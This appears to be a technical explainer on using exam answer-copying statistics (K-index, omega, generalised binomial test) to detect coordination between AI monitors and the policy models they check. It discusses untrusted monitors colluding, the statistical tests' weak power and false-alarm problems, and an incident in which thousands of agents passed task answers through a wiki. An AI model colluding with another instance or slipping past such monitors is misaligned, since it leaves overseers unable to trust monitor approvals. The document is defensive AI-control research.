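# Using answer-copying statistics to detect coordination among AI monitors

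## What answer-copying statistics measure and why they might apply to AI monitors

An answer-copying index is a statistic that testing organisations use to look for cheating on multiple-choice exams. Suppose two candidates who sat the same paper give twelve identical wrong answers. One may have copied from the other, or both may have found the same wrong options tempting. The index estimates how often two people working independently would agree this much. A very small value gives the organisation a reason to check the seating plan, but it does not establish that either candidate copied.

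AI developers have a similar problem. They use one model to check another model's work, sometimes using copies of the same model for both roles, and they need to know whether the checker's approval reflects an independent judgement. Answer-copying statistics are an obvious thing to try because they need only the two sets of answers. Whether they work depends mostly on what "independent" means for two systems that learned from the same data.

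### The test behind an index

Every index starts from a null hypothesis, the default claim, which is rejected only if the data are strong enough evidence against it. *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2014) defines the null hypothesis as the copier (the candidate under suspicion) having taken zero answers from the source (the candidate whose answers may have been taken). The data are usually the number of matches, which are items on which the two gave the same answer, right or wrong. A null model, which describes how answers arise without copying, gives a match probability for each item. An analyst can use those probabilities to calculate how many matches to expect and how far above that number a pair might land by chance.

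The p-value is the chance, under the null model, of at least as many matches as the pair has. A p-value of one in a thousand means that one independent pair in a thousand would agree at least this much. The p-value is easily mistaken for the chance that the pair is innocent, which also depends on how common copying is and on any other evidence.

Whether the two candidates' matching answers are suspicious depends heavily on the null model. Suppose both missed the same twenty questions, each with four wrong options, and chose the same wrong option on twelve. If every wrong option were equally tempting, the match probability on each question would be one quarter. Five matches would be typical, and about one independent pair in a thousand would have twelve or more. Now suppose the answer sheets are the same, but most people who miss these questions pick the same wrong option, so that the match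 probability is one half. Ten matches would be typical, and one independent pair in four would have twelve or more.

Romero and colleagues prove that, when the match probabilities are known, flagging pairs with many matches is the most powerful test based on the number of matches. In practice someone has to estimate those probabilities, so the guarantee no longer holds.

An index can flag a pair that did not copy, which is a false alarm, or miss a pair that did. Its power is the chance that it flags a pair that copied. A stricter threshold reduces both false alarms and power, and the right threshold depends on how many pairs the analyst examines. *Detecting excessive similarity in answers on multiple choice exams* (Wesolowsky, 2000) gives the example of a class of 400, which contains 79,800 pairs. A score three standard deviations above expectation is strong evidence against two students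 whom an invigilator had already reported. Across the whole class, though, a normal curve would put roughly 108 innocent pairs above that score, so the threshold needs to be much higher for pairs identified only by scanning the class.

Answer-copying statistics rely on an assumption of conditional independence. Two strong candidates agree on most items because both know the material, so a null model has to account for each candidate's ability and each item's difficulty. Given those, it treats one candidate's answer as carrying no information about the other's. Wesolowsky reports that the most common plea of accused students was that "our answers are similar because we studied together", which amounts to claiming that conditional independence fails.

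If 400 students sit in a single column, 399 pairs are neighbours and the other 79,401 pairs presumably have no chance to copy. Pairs of respondents who could not have communicated are called isolated pairs. If the null model leaves out something that makes students in general agree, the isolated pairs will also agree more often than the model predicts, and the analyst will see this.

### Policy models and monitors

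In the AI setting, the policy model does the task, such as writing code or answering questions, and the monitor checks its outputs. An instance is one running copy of a model, and two instances can share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. A monitor is untrusted if its operator cannot assume it checks faithfully. If an untrusted monitor and a policy model coordinate, the monitor's approval is no longer evidence that the work is sound.

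Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it had used Claude models extensively as graders, monitors and scorers while training and evaluating Claude Opus 4.6, and that this could make collusion possible. The company judged collusion unlikely. Its main evidence was tens of hours of manual transcript review in the settings it considered most important. A substantial minority of that review covered transcripts that were selected without using the models' own scores. Anthropic also ran a few small tests in which a model acting as a monitor might have been tempted to overlook bad behaviour by another instance of itself, and saw nothing concerning. Those tests relied largely on automatic grading by an earlier Claude model.

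An answer-copying index would require no access to a model's internals and no recording of a suspicious message, and the analyst could state its false-alarm rate in advance and check it. Checking that rate is easier with AI monitors than with exam candidates, because a developer can create isolated pairs at will by running instances with no channel between them, while a testing organisation has to find pairs of candidates who happened to sit far apart.

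The drawback is that exam models assume answers are conditionally independent, meaning that without copying, they are independent once ability and item difficulty are accounted for. This is already doubtful for two students who studied together, and it is doubtful for any two model instances with the same weights because their training was identical.

### Why two answer sheets agree

Two respondents may agree because both are right. Competent models ordinarily agree on easy items for this reason, so their agreement reveals little about copying. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a 2026 study of students who copy from AI assistants, uses a test that weights each question separately and gives the most weight to matches that are common among copiers and rare in genuine work. A correct answer that nearly everyone gives is not rare in genuine work. An odd error may meet both conditions, which is why people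 who look for cheating have focused so much on shared mistakes.

They may also agree because of a common cause, meaning anything other than contact that pushes both towards the same answer. For students it might be a teacher's mistake or a badly worded question. For models it might be the same training data or the same phrasing in a prompt. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies the simplest case, in which two models separately judge the same fixed claims. How often both accept the same false claim depends on each model's error rate and on how strongly their errors correlate. In the paper's example, one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the first model also accepted every false claim that the second accepted, this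 would happen 5% of the time, ten times as often, without any contact between them.

The remaining possibility is that one respondent influences the other. Among AI systems, the relevant form of influence is coordination, which is dependence between instances' answers that arises because the instances signal to each other or pursue a joint aim. The test is meant to find only this kind of agreement.

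The line between coordination and a common cause is not always clear. Two instances might have learned the same undesirable aim in training and act on it without exchanging anything. An operator would want to know about that, and this report counts it as coordination, but in the answers it could look exactly like a common cause.

An answer-copying index measures whatever agreement the null model leaves unexplained, so it cannot separate these kinds of agreement by itself. A null model built for human exams accounts for two people both knowing the answer, and it can account for popular wrong options if the analyst estimates them from the right population. It does not account for shared weights. If the index were applied unchanged to two instances of one AI model, it would probably flag pairs that never had any contact. Their answers would be dependent, but the flag would not help detect coordination.

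### Where the indices come from

The earliest methods counted the wrong answers that two examinees shared. In 1927 Bird found an average of 4 identical wrong answers in random pairs of answer sheets from a 149-item test, against 17 to 31 for four examinees whom a proctor had seen behaving suspiciously. By the 1940s other researchers had replaced the comparison sample with a formula that assumed examinees were equally likely to choose any wrong option, which was quicker but less realistic.

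Angoff (1972), in *The Development of Statistical Indices for Detecting Cheaters*, used data from real pairs of people who took the SAT, the American college admissions test. He assembled two samples in which nobody could have copied from anybody else, and a third from a test centre believed to be free of cheating. He developed eight indices, tried them on known and admitted copiers, and ended with two that the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, put into operation. Later work usually cites the journal version, Angoff (1974).

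Frary, Tideman and Watts (1977), in *Indices of Cheating on Multiple-Choice Tests*, moved to modelling each examinee's chance of giving a particular answer. Their abstract says the indices reflect the probability that the agreement "was due to chance", which makes it easy to misread p-values in the way described above. Holland (1996), in *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees*, set out the theory of the K-index, which ETS used and which is based only on wrong answers. Wollack's omega index (1997) derives the probability of each option from a statistical model of the examinee's ability and the item. Van der Linden and Sotaridona (2006) developed a test, now usually called the generalised binomial test (GBT), for cases where honest answers follow a known response model.

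Research on answer-copying statistics continues. *Detecting suspicious persons in multiple-choice tests* (Uçar and Doğan, 2026) compares omega with GBT in the context of the move to unsupervised online exams during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Over these decades, researchers mostly refined the null model, which predicts how much two answer sheets would agree without copying, and hardly changed how they measured agreement itself. The main task for AI monitors is also building the null model, and Angoff's samples of people who could not have copied are a closer precedent for that than the later response models.

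### Whether anyone has tried this on AI monitors

As of December 2026, no known published study applies any of these indices to a monitor and the policy model it checks, or to several monitors of the same policy model. Claims about how well the method would work in these cases are therefore extrapolations from human exams and related AI research.

Answer-matching statistics have also been applied to people copying from AI. *Fighting Fire with Fire* is one example. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026), a study of a much-publicised classroom episode, cites both the omega and the GBT papers. Research on collusion between AI systems has borrowed from other fields. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) draws its human precedents from cartel enforcement, procurement and market regulation,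 including statistical screens for rigged bids.

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) use the same statistical terms as the exam literature in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. Their null hypothesis is that no agent colludes, and the alternative is that at least one subgroup does. They know of no test that is the most powerful against every possible subgroup, which matters when testing a panel of monitors without knowing which ones might be colluding. However, their detector uses the models' internal activations rather than comparing answers.

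Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, show how such a detector can succeed for the wrong reason. They added agents that were told to collude but refused. Their best detector separated colluders from refusers perfectly, scoring 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, but it fell to 0.61 once they removed the instruction from the text it was processing. It had mostly picked up the wording of the prompt. The same thing can happen to an answer-copying index if the suspected pair and the isolated pairs differ in their prompts as well as in their opportunity to coordinate.

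*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) is the closest work so far. It analyses the public logs of an incident in which thousands of AI agents used a small wiki to pass each other task answers. The paper tests whether different agents edited the same pages close together in time more often than they would if the agents' names were shuffled at random. The first run gave a p-value of about 0.0005, but this was an artefact of the code, which had admitted only pairs of edits by different agents. All 2,286,667 pairs in the pool therefore counted as coordination before the test began.

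With the error fixed, edits by the same agent clustered significantly, but the statistic showed no excess of coordination between agents. The earlier finding was an artifact of the faulty null model. Yet the agents were clearly communicating, as Murtuza classed 4,320 revisions, 31.6% of the total, as messages relayed between them. The corrected test, which measured the timing of edits, missed this coordination even though it was visible in the text of the pages.

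## How to compute the main indices

The K-index, omega and the generalised binomial test differ in which matches they count and how they estimate the chance of each. Most of the formulas below appear in RDocumentation's *CopyDetect1*, the manual page for an R package that computes all three.

### The K-index

The K-index looks only at items that the source got wrong. An analyst computes it as follows.

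1. Count the source's wrong answers. Call this number W.
2. Count the items on which the copier gave the same wrong answer as the source. Call this number m.
3. Take the examinees who have as many wrong answers as the copier. Count how many wrong answers each of them shares with the source, and average these counts. Dividing the average by W gives p, the chance that someone at the copier's level shares any one of the source's wrong answers.
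4. Calculate the probability of at least m successes in W independent trials, each of which succeeds with probability p.

As a formula, K = Σ C(W, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵂ⁻ʲ, where j runs from m to W and C(W, j) is the number of ways to pick j items out of W.

Suppose the source has 20 wrong answers and the copier shares 12 of them. Examinees with the copier's score share six of them with the source on average, so p is 6/20, or 0.3. The probability of exactly 12 shared answers is 0.0039 and the probability of 13 or more is 0.0013, so K is about 0.005, which means about one independent pair in 200 would share at least 12.

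The third step accounts for ability by using a comparison group with the same score as the copier, because a candidate with forty wrong answers will share more of them with the source by chance than a candidate with five. K is sensitive to the average number of wrong answers this group shares with the source. It would be 0.02 if the average were seven and 0.06 if it were eight, and a group of three or four people is too small to estimate the average that precisely.

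The variants K1 and K2 avoid this problem by fitting a straight line or a curve through the averages of all the score groups and using it to predict the copier's value. The variant S1 also replaces the binomial distribution with a Poisson distribution, which is more spread out for the same average. If the predicted average in the example were still six, S1 would give 0.02, four times the value from K.

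The binomial formula uses one probability for all 20 items, although some wrong options are much more popular than others. Suppose the match probability were 0.5 on ten of the items and 0.1 on the other ten. The average would still be 0.3, but the true chance of 12 or more matches would be 0.002 instead of the formula's 0.005. Ignoring the variation makes this pair look less suspicious than it is. Holland found that the K-index also overstates the probability of chance matches in the situations where ETS typically used it.

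A more serious drawback is that the K-index can detect copying only if the source makes mistakes. If the source has three wrong answers and p is 0.3, the lowest possible K is 0.027, which occurs when the copier shares all three. Lewis and Thayer (1998), in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying*, studied a later version that ETS based on the same count. They point out that it has no power when the source has no wrong answers, and conclude that its power to detect substantial copying is quite low even when the source has relatively many. A policy model that rarely makes mistakes would be a poor source for this index.

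### Omega and the nominal response model

Omega uses every item, including those that the source answered correctly, so it has more data than the K-index. In *Statistical properties of the K-index for detecting answer copying*, Sotaridona and Meijer (2002) found that omega detected more simulated copiers than the K-index did in groups of 100 and 500 examinees.

For each item, omega needs the chance that the copier, working alone, would have picked the option that the source picked. The usual way to get it is the nominal response model, which Bock published in 1972. The model gives each respondent a single ability, θ, which is zero for an average respondent. It gives each option v of an item an intercept, ξᵥ, for how attractive the option is to a respondent of ability zero, and a slope, λᵥ, for how its attractiveness changes with ability. The probability that a respondent picks option v is

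P(v) = exp(ξᵥ + λᵥθ) / Σₕ exp(ξₕ + λₕθ)

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over all the item's options, so that the probabilities add up to one. The table works this out for an invented item with three options.

| Option | Intercept ξ | Slope λ | Probability at θ = 0 | Probability at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
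| C | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

If the copier's ability is 0, the chance of a match is 0.58 when the source chose A but only 0.10 when the source chose C. A match on C is therefore much stronger evidence of copying than a match on A, and the model accounts for this without a special rule for wrong answers.

Software estimates the intercepts and slopes from the answers of many respondents, then estimates each respondent's ability from their own answer sheet. A developer with only a handful of distinct models has too few respondents to estimate the intercepts and slopes well, no matter how many items the models answer.

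The probabilities are simpler to compute for Wesolowsky's index, which Romero and colleagues compare with omega. A student's chance of answering an item correctly is (1 − (1 − r)ᵃ)^(1/a), where r is the share of all students who got the item right. The analyst adjusts a for each student until the predicted score equals the actual one. On an item that half the class got right, the probability is 0.5 for a student with a = 1 and 0.87 for a student with a = 2. If a student misses an item, the chance of each wrong option is its share of all the wrong answers to that item.

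Once the analyst has the probabilities, omega takes little arithmetic. Let Pᵢ be the probability that the copier picks the source's option on item i. The expected number of matches, E, is the sum of the Pᵢ. The variance, σ², is the sum of Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ). If the pair has O observed matches, then

ω = (O − E) / σ

which is the number of standard deviations by which the pair exceeds expectation. The analyst gets the p-value from the upper tail of a normal curve.

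If a test has 40 items, and Pᵢ is 0.8 on half of them and 0.3 on the other half, the expected number of matches is 16 + 6 = 22. The variance is 3.2 + 4.2 = 7.4, so the standard deviation is 2.72. A pair with 31 matches has an omega of (31 − 22)/2.72 = 3.31 and a p-value of about 0.0005.

RDocumentation prints the formula with the sign reversed, as E − O. An analyst who coded it that way and looked for large positive values would flag pairs that agree unusually little. The package's own code, *R/omega2.R* (2020), correctly uses O − E.

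The analyst must also decide how to treat blanks. According to the package's manual page for multiple-choice data, *similarity2*, two blanks on the same item count as an identical wrong answer. When only the source left a blank, the code for omega fills it with the wrong option that the copier was most likely to choose. These conventions may be harmless on an exam with few blanks. For an AI system, the equivalent of a blank is a refusal or an answer in an unreadable format. Two instances of one model might well refuse the same items, and the first convention would count each shared refusal as a shared mistake.

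### The generalised binomial test

Omega treats the source's answers as fixed and asks how likely the copier was to reproduce them. The generalised binomial test, or GBT, treats both respondents' answers as uncertain. The match probability on an item is the chance that both pick A, plus the chance that both pick B, and so on:

πᵢ = Σᵥ Pᶜ(v) Pˢ(v)

where Pᶜ(v) and Pˢ(v) are the probabilities that the copier and the source pick option v. For the three-option item above, with a copier of ability 0 and a source of ability 1, this is 0.58 × 0.84 + 0.32 × 0.14 + 0.10 × 0.02, or about 0.54.

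If the data record only whether each answer was right or wrong, the only two terms are the chance that both respondents are right and the chance that both are wrong. Two respondents who chose different wrong options then count as matching. Monitors that only approve or reject also give two terms, since there is only one way to be wrong.

The number of matches is the sum of one yes-or-no outcome per item, each with its own probability, so it follows a Poisson-binomial distribution. This is an ordinary binomial when all the probabilities are equal. The package's code, *R/gbt2.R*, computes the distribution by adding one item at a time. An item with match probability π raises the count by one with probability π and leaves it unchanged with probability 1 − π. This avoids listing every possible set of matching items, of which there are more than 273 million for 31 matches on 40 items.

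Here is that calculation for a test of five items with match probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Each row shows the distribution of the count so far.

| After item | π | 0 matches | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.900 | | | | |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.040 | 0.420 | 0.540 | | | |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.230 | 0.480 | 0.270 | | |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.012 | 0.146 | 0.380 | 0.354 | 0.108 | |
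| 5 | 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.106 | 0.310 | 0.362 | 0.182 | 0.032 |

A pair that matches on all five items has an exact p-value of 0.032. The expected number of matches is 2.7 and the standard deviation is 1.01, so five matches are 2.27 standard deviations above expectation, which gives a p-value of 0.012 under the normal curve. An analyst who used the normal curve and flagged every pair with a p-value below 0.02 would expect a false alarm rate of at most 2% but get 3.2%.

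The discrepancy exists because a count takes only whole values, while the normal curve is continuous. The standard correction is to measure from 4.5 instead of 5, which gives 0.038 here, much closer to the exact figure. The package's omega code doesn't make this correction. The approximation improves on longer tests. In the 40-item example it gave 0.0005, compared with an exact figure of 0.0007.

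*The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019) derives the normal approximation from the central limit theorem but bounds only its absolute error. An error of 0.02 hardly matters when the p-value is 0.4 but matters a great deal when it is 0.012, and analysts looking for copiers work almost entirely with small p-values.

In simulations of 30-item tests, Uçar and Doğan found that omega produced more false alarms than GBT in every condition when each index was used alone. The normal approximation may be part of the reason, but the indices also differ in whether they hold the source's answers fixed. Romero and colleagues computed omega on Colombian school exams with both the normal approximation and an exact calculation. The exact calculation produced more false alarms when the source's answers were held fixed, so analysts cannot assume that it will bring the false-alarm rate down to its nominal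 level.

A short test also limits how small the p-value can be. The lowest possible value on the five-item test is 0.032, so the test can never flag anyone at a threshold of 0.01. Screening many pairs makes this worse because it requires a lower threshold. In *Comparing Clustering Methods in Group-level Test Collusion Detection*, Peng sets the threshold for GBT at 0.05 divided by the number of pairs. A panel of ten monitors has 45 pairs, which makes the threshold about 0.001. If the match probability is 0.5 on every item, two monitors would have to agree on all ten items of a ten-item test to reach it.

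The same arithmetic gives the power of the test. *Detecting Answer Copying* (van der Linden and Sotaridona, 2006) shows that the distribution of matches under honest work extends easily to copying, by setting the match probability to 1 on each copied item. Suppose the copier in the five-item example copies two answers, and the analyst flags only pairs with five matches. If the copied items are the last two, the remaining three match by chance with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, so the power is 0.27. If they are the first two, the power is only 0.06, because the copier would probably have matched on those items anyway. The average over all ten possible choices of two copied items is 0.14. Someone planning a test can do this calculation before collecting any data to find out whether the test is long enough to be worth running.

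GBT gives every match the same weight, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. The M4 index, which Maynes proposed in 2014, counts right and wrong matches separately, so each item has three possible outcomes: a right match, a wrong match or no match. *Computation of the Response Similarity Index M4 in R* (Zopluoglu, 2019) gives an example with eight items, on which an independent pair would average 3.75 right matches and 1.17 wrong ones. Any five matches on this test have a GBT p-value of 0.64. The M4 p-value is 0.53 if all five are right, 0.45 if two are wrong, 0.03 if four are wrong and 0.004 if all five are wrong.

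Zopluoglu also applies M4 to two strong examinees on a real 56-item exam. The p-value was 0.557, even though they were both right on 40 items and both wrong on another three.

### One-way and mutual copying

Omega is usually conditional, meaning that it takes the source's answers as given, while GBT is unconditional. Analysts can combine either approach with an exact distribution or a normal curve, and Romero and colleagues tested omega in all four combinations.

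The two approaches can give very different match probabilities on the three-option item. If both respondents chose C, the conditional probability is 0.10, because a copier of ability 0 seldom picks C. The unconditional probability is 0.54, because it averages over all the answers the pair might have given, and most of that probability comes from both choosing A. When a source makes several unusual errors, the expected number of matches is therefore low under the conditional approach, and copying those errors stands out.

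The conditional version also depends on which student the analyst treats as the copier and which as the source. It may reject the hypothesis that the first student copied nothing from the second without rejecting the hypothesis that the second copied nothing from the first. The unconditional version gives the same result if the roles are swapped.

Romero and colleagues recommend choosing the version that matches the suspected behaviour. The conditional version fits if one student looked at the sheet of another who was not cooperating. It doesn't fit if the students copied from each other or worked out their answers together, because neither sheet is a fixed original.

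For AI systems, the conditional version suits a monitor that simply adopts the policy model's answers, with the policy model as the source. The unconditional version suits several monitors that settle on a joint verdict. It also suits a policy model that shapes its answers so that a cooperating monitor will recognise them, even though the policy model answers first. Most coordination involves both sides, so the unconditional version is the more natural starting point. An analyst should choose one version before seeing the results, since running both and reporting the smaller p-value would raise the false-alarm rate.

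van der Linden and Lewis (2015), in *Bayesian Checks on Cheating on Tests*, call the choice of whether to condition on the source's answers arbitrary, and avoid it by calculating the odds that cheating took place. Their method starts from prior odds, which can reflect circumstantial evidence such as an invigilator's report, and updates them with the answers. In a simplified version for the five-item test, five matches have a probability of 0.14 if the copier took two answers at random and 0.032 if there was no copying, so seeing them multiplies the odds of copying by about 4.4. Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 become roughly 1 to 230. The method requires someone to state prior odds, and for coordination between AI systems there is little experience to base them on.

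### Why the indices flag high counts

The optimality proof by Romero and colleagues rests on the premise that the match probabilities are **known**.

It uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two fully specified hypotheses. Each possible result has a likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the second hypothesis divided by its probability under the first. Among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, the test that flags the results with the highest ratios is the most powerful.

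The first hypothesis is that the copier copied nothing, so the number of matches follows the Poisson-binomial distribution with match probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on. The second is that the copier copied the answers to a particular set of items, so the match probability on those items becomes 1 and the others stay the same.

Suppose the copier in the five-item example took only the answer to the last item. The ratio is then 0 for no matches, because copying one answer guarantees at least one match. For one to five matches, it is 0.11, 0.47, 1.05, 1.95 and 3.33. The ratio rises with every additional match, so flagging the highest ratios is the same as flagging the highest match counts.

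To see that this always happens, let g(x) be the probability of x matches on all the items except the copied one, which has match probability π. If the copier took that answer, x matches in total require x − 1 elsewhere, which has probability g(x − 1). Without copying, the probability of x matches is πg(x − 1) + (1 − π)g(x). Dividing the first by the second gives

1 / (π + (1 − π) g(x)/g(x − 1))

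In a Poisson-binomial distribution, g(x)/g(x − 1) gets smaller as x increases. The denominator therefore shrinks and the ratio grows. The same argument, repeated one item at a time, covers any number of copied items.

The threshold depends only on the honest distribution and the chosen false-alarm rate, not on which answers the copier took. The same rule is therefore the most powerful one against every possible set of copied items, which makes the test uniformly most powerful.

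The result applies only to tests that use the match count, which doesn't show which items matched. If a copier copies each answer with probability 0.3, a match on an item with π = 0.9 multiplies the odds of copying by 1.03, while a match on an item with π = 0.3 multiplies them by 1.7. A test that gives rarer matches more weight can therefore outperform any test based on the count, even when the probabilities are known.

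The larger difficulty is that the proof assumes the match probabilities are known, so it does not cover errors in estimating them. In the 40-item example, if every true match probability were 0.05 higher than the analyst's estimate, the expected number of matches would be 24 instead of 22, and the p-value for 31 matches would be 0.004 instead of 0.0005.

### The assumptions behind the calculations

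A p-value from omega or GBT relies on the following assumptions. The K-index relies on a cruder form of them, using a score group instead of a response model.

- **The option probabilities are correct.** This covers both the popularity of each option and the respondents' abilities. Copying can itself distort the ability estimate: someone who takes twenty answers from a strong source gets a higher score, the model treats that person as more able, and the expected number of matches rises. The index then has less power than a calculation with the true ability would suggest.

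- **Matches on different items are independent.** The formula for the variance adds up the items as if each were a separate trial. Suppose the 40 items were really 20 pairs of near-duplicates, so that a match on one always came with a match on the other. The variance would double, and the p-value for 31 matches would be about 0.01 instead of 0.0005. Ten questions about the same piece of code could have a similar effect. Zopluoglu urges researchers to check before computing M4 that a single ability is enough to describe the respondents and that the items are independent once the model accounts for it.

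- **The two respondents are independent, given their abilities.** GBT relies on this conditional independence when it multiplies the respondents' probabilities together. *Detection of cheating by decimation algorithm* (2014) makes this assumption explicit by adding a term to the response model for each pair of students. The term is zero for honest pairs and positive for cheating ones. But a common cause could make the term positive as well. For two instances of one AI model, that cause would include shared leanings towards particular wrong options, which a single ability score cannot represent.

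## How the indices perform on human exams

Researchers can measure an index's false-alarm rate by running it on isolated pairs, who had no chance to copy from each other. Power is harder to measure because hardly anyone has a large set of real answer sheets on which every copied answer is known. So researchers either alter honest answer sheets to imitate copying or check whether the index flags more pairs where copying was easier. They may call an index "validated" after only one of these checks.

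### False alarms among isolated pairs

Romero and colleagues tested omega and Wesolowsky's index on 12 national exams that Colombian fifth and ninth graders took in 2009. The exams covered mathematics, language and science, and each had 36 to 54 questions. For each exam, the researchers drew 100,000 pairs of students who sat in different rooms and counted how many pairs each index flagged at a threshold of one in a thousand. An index with the intended false-alarm rate would flag about 100 of them.

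The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the 12 exams. The conditional versions take the source's answers as given, and the standardised versions use a normal curve instead of the exact distribution.

| Index | Version | Lowest rate per 1,000 pairs | Highest rate per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | Unconditional, exact | 0.42 | 1.22 |
| Omega | Unconditional, standardised | 0.23 | 0.99 |
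| Omega | Conditional, exact | 1.28 | 1.61 |
| Omega | Conditional, standardised | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| Wesolowsky | Unconditional, exact | 0.66 | 2.15 |
| Wesolowsky | Unconditional, standardised | 0.41 | 1.69 |
| Wesolowsky | Conditional, exact | 1.70 | 2.59 |
| Wesolowsky | Conditional, standardised | 0.76 | 1.53 |

With 100,000 pairs, sampling error could easily produce a rate from 0.8 to 1.2 false alarms per thousand. The exact conditional omega was above that range on all 12 exams, while the standardised conditional omega never rose above it. None of the versions was wildly wrong, as the worst result in the table is 2.59 false alarms per thousand instead of one.

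The exact calculation did worse than the approximation. If the match probabilities were right and the items independent, an exact test would exceed its nominal false-alarm rate only through sampling error, so the excess suggests that the response model was slightly wrong about real students. The standardised version used the same probabilities, so its approximation error must have happened to offset the model's error. The errors might not cancel on a different exam, which is a good reason to measure the false-alarm rate again whenever the test or the population changes.

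These rates also come from pairs of students who were mostly strangers. Each exam took place in more than a thousand rooms, so two students from different rooms would usually have come from different schools. Students suspected of copying tend to be classmates, who have more in common.

Allen (2012), in *Relationships of Examinee Pair Characteristics and Item Response Similarity*, dealt with part of this problem by using isolated pairs who had attended the same high school but taken the ACT, an American college admissions test, at different centres. He also calculated p-values directly from these pairs, rather than using them to check p-values from a response model. A comparison sample used this way is called a norm group.

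Allen built a separate norm group for each combination of scores. To assess two examinees who got 20 and 35 mathematics questions right, for example, an analyst looks up the isolated pairs with those two scores. The p-value is the share of those pairs that had at least as many identical wrong answers as the suspected pair. Each norm group contained between 8,171 and 748,990 pairs, drawn from six years of testing.

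This method needs no assumptions about how attractive each option is or whether items are independent, because any such effects are already present in the norm group. Its main drawback is that it needs a lot of data. A group of 8,171 pairs is too small to establish a p-value much below one in 8,000, and if the suspected pair has more identical wrong answers than any pair in the group, the estimated p-value is zero.

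Allen also used the norm groups to test the normal curve, which fitted the middle of the distributions well but not the upper tail. Under a normal curve, 0.13% of pairs should be more than three standard deviations above the average. The median across the norm groups was 0.54% in mathematics, 0.42% in reading, 0.40% in science and 0.25% in English. An analyst who relied on the normal curve in mathematics would therefore have raised about four times as many false alarms as intended.

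Part of the gap arises because counts of fairly rare events are skewed. A binomial count with 40 trials and a mean of 8 exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations 0.29% of the time. The rest may reflect differences between test forms, which Allen combined in the same norm groups, or similarities between examinees that their scores do not capture. The Colombian results for standardised omega do not contradict this, because omega counts all matches and Allen counted only identical wrong answers.

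### Measuring power with simulated copying

To measure power, Romero and colleagues simulated copying in the same isolated pairs. They picked k items at random and replaced the copier's answers on those items with the source's. They then ran the index on the altered answer sheets. The share of pairs it flagged was its power at that level of copying. They repeated this for k = 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on, up to the length of the exam.

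Items on which the two students already agreed counted towards k. If a pair agreed on half the exam before the change, copying ten answers would add only about five matches. This is realistic, since a copier may well take an answer they would have given anyway, but it makes small amounts of copying hard to detect at a strict threshold. In the earlier 40-item example, where half the items had a match probability of 0.8 and half 0.3, a threshold of one in a thousand requires 31 matches. A student who copied the answers to ten randomly chosen items would reach 31 matches about 5% of the time, rising to about 60% with twenty items.

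Romero and colleagues discarded the versions that raised too many false alarms and compared the power of the rest. Standardised conditional omega had the highest power at every level of copying on all 12 exams.

The researchers simulated copying on real answer sheets. Real copiers probably don't choose items at random. They might copy only the answers to questions they find difficult, which would add more matches per copied answer, or copy a run of consecutive answers while the invigilator looks away. *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education*, which simulated advance knowledge of questions and a form of collusion, acknowledges that its results depend on how it simulated the cheating. A power figure applies to the kind of copying simulated, and other strategies could be easier or harder to detect.

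Uçar and Doğan simulated the honest answers as well. They generated right-or-wrong answers to 30 items, seated 150 examinees at random in a virtual room, and had low-scoring examinees copy 10%, 40% or 60% of the answers of someone in front of or beside them. They varied the test's difficulty and the copier's ability, and ran each combination 100 times with a threshold of 5%.

When each index ran alone, omega generally had less power and more false alarms than GBT. This appears to conflict with the Colombian study, where the unconditional exact version of omega, which is essentially GBT, had less power than standardised conditional omega. The form of the data may explain the difference. The Colombian data recorded which option each student chose, so a conditional index could pick out unusual errors. Uçar and Doğan's data recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong, which is closer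 to the case of monitors that only approve or reject.

They also tried screening individuals before comparing pairs. One type of screen was a person-fit statistic, which measures how unusual an examinee's pattern of right and wrong answers is for someone of that ability. A second used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to look for changes in an examinee's estimated ability. They then ran omega or GBT only on examinees who failed the screen and the people sitting near them.

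Screening reduced false alarms for both indices. In the condition where omega alone did best, it wrongly flagged 1.85% of cases. That rate fell to 1% or less after the person-fit screens and to practically zero after the divergence screen. GBT combined with the divergence screen had the highest power in every condition.

For that screen, Uçar and Doğan compared ability distributions with and without the simulated cheating. A testing organisation would instead need earlier results from the same people that it knew to be honest, and it often wouldn't have them. The simulation also could not measure false alarms caused by honest examinees resembling each other for reasons other than ability, such as a shared background, because the response model made their answers conditionally independent.

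### Seating as a test of contact

In *Catching Cheating Students*, Levitt and Lin (2015) studied real copying in a 2012 introductory science course with 242 students at a top American university. One teaching assistant supervised the 50-question third midterm in a nearly full room. After two students said they had seen cheating, the professor asked Levitt and Lin to investigate.

The midterm had a seating plan, so neighbours could be compared with other pairs of students. An average pair shared 2.34 wrong answers, and neighbours shared 1.1 more. Neighbours also shared 1.2 more right answers, a much smaller increase relative to the average of 31.

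The seating pattern supports copying as the explanation. Pairs with another student between them shared about 0.6 extra wrong answers, which could happen if three students were passing answers along. Pairs with an empty seat between them had a small, statistically insignificant excess. Students sitting one behind the other, where copying was difficult, had no excess. If the excess came from friends or students of similar ability sitting in the same part of the room, front-to-back pairs should have shared extra wrong answers too.

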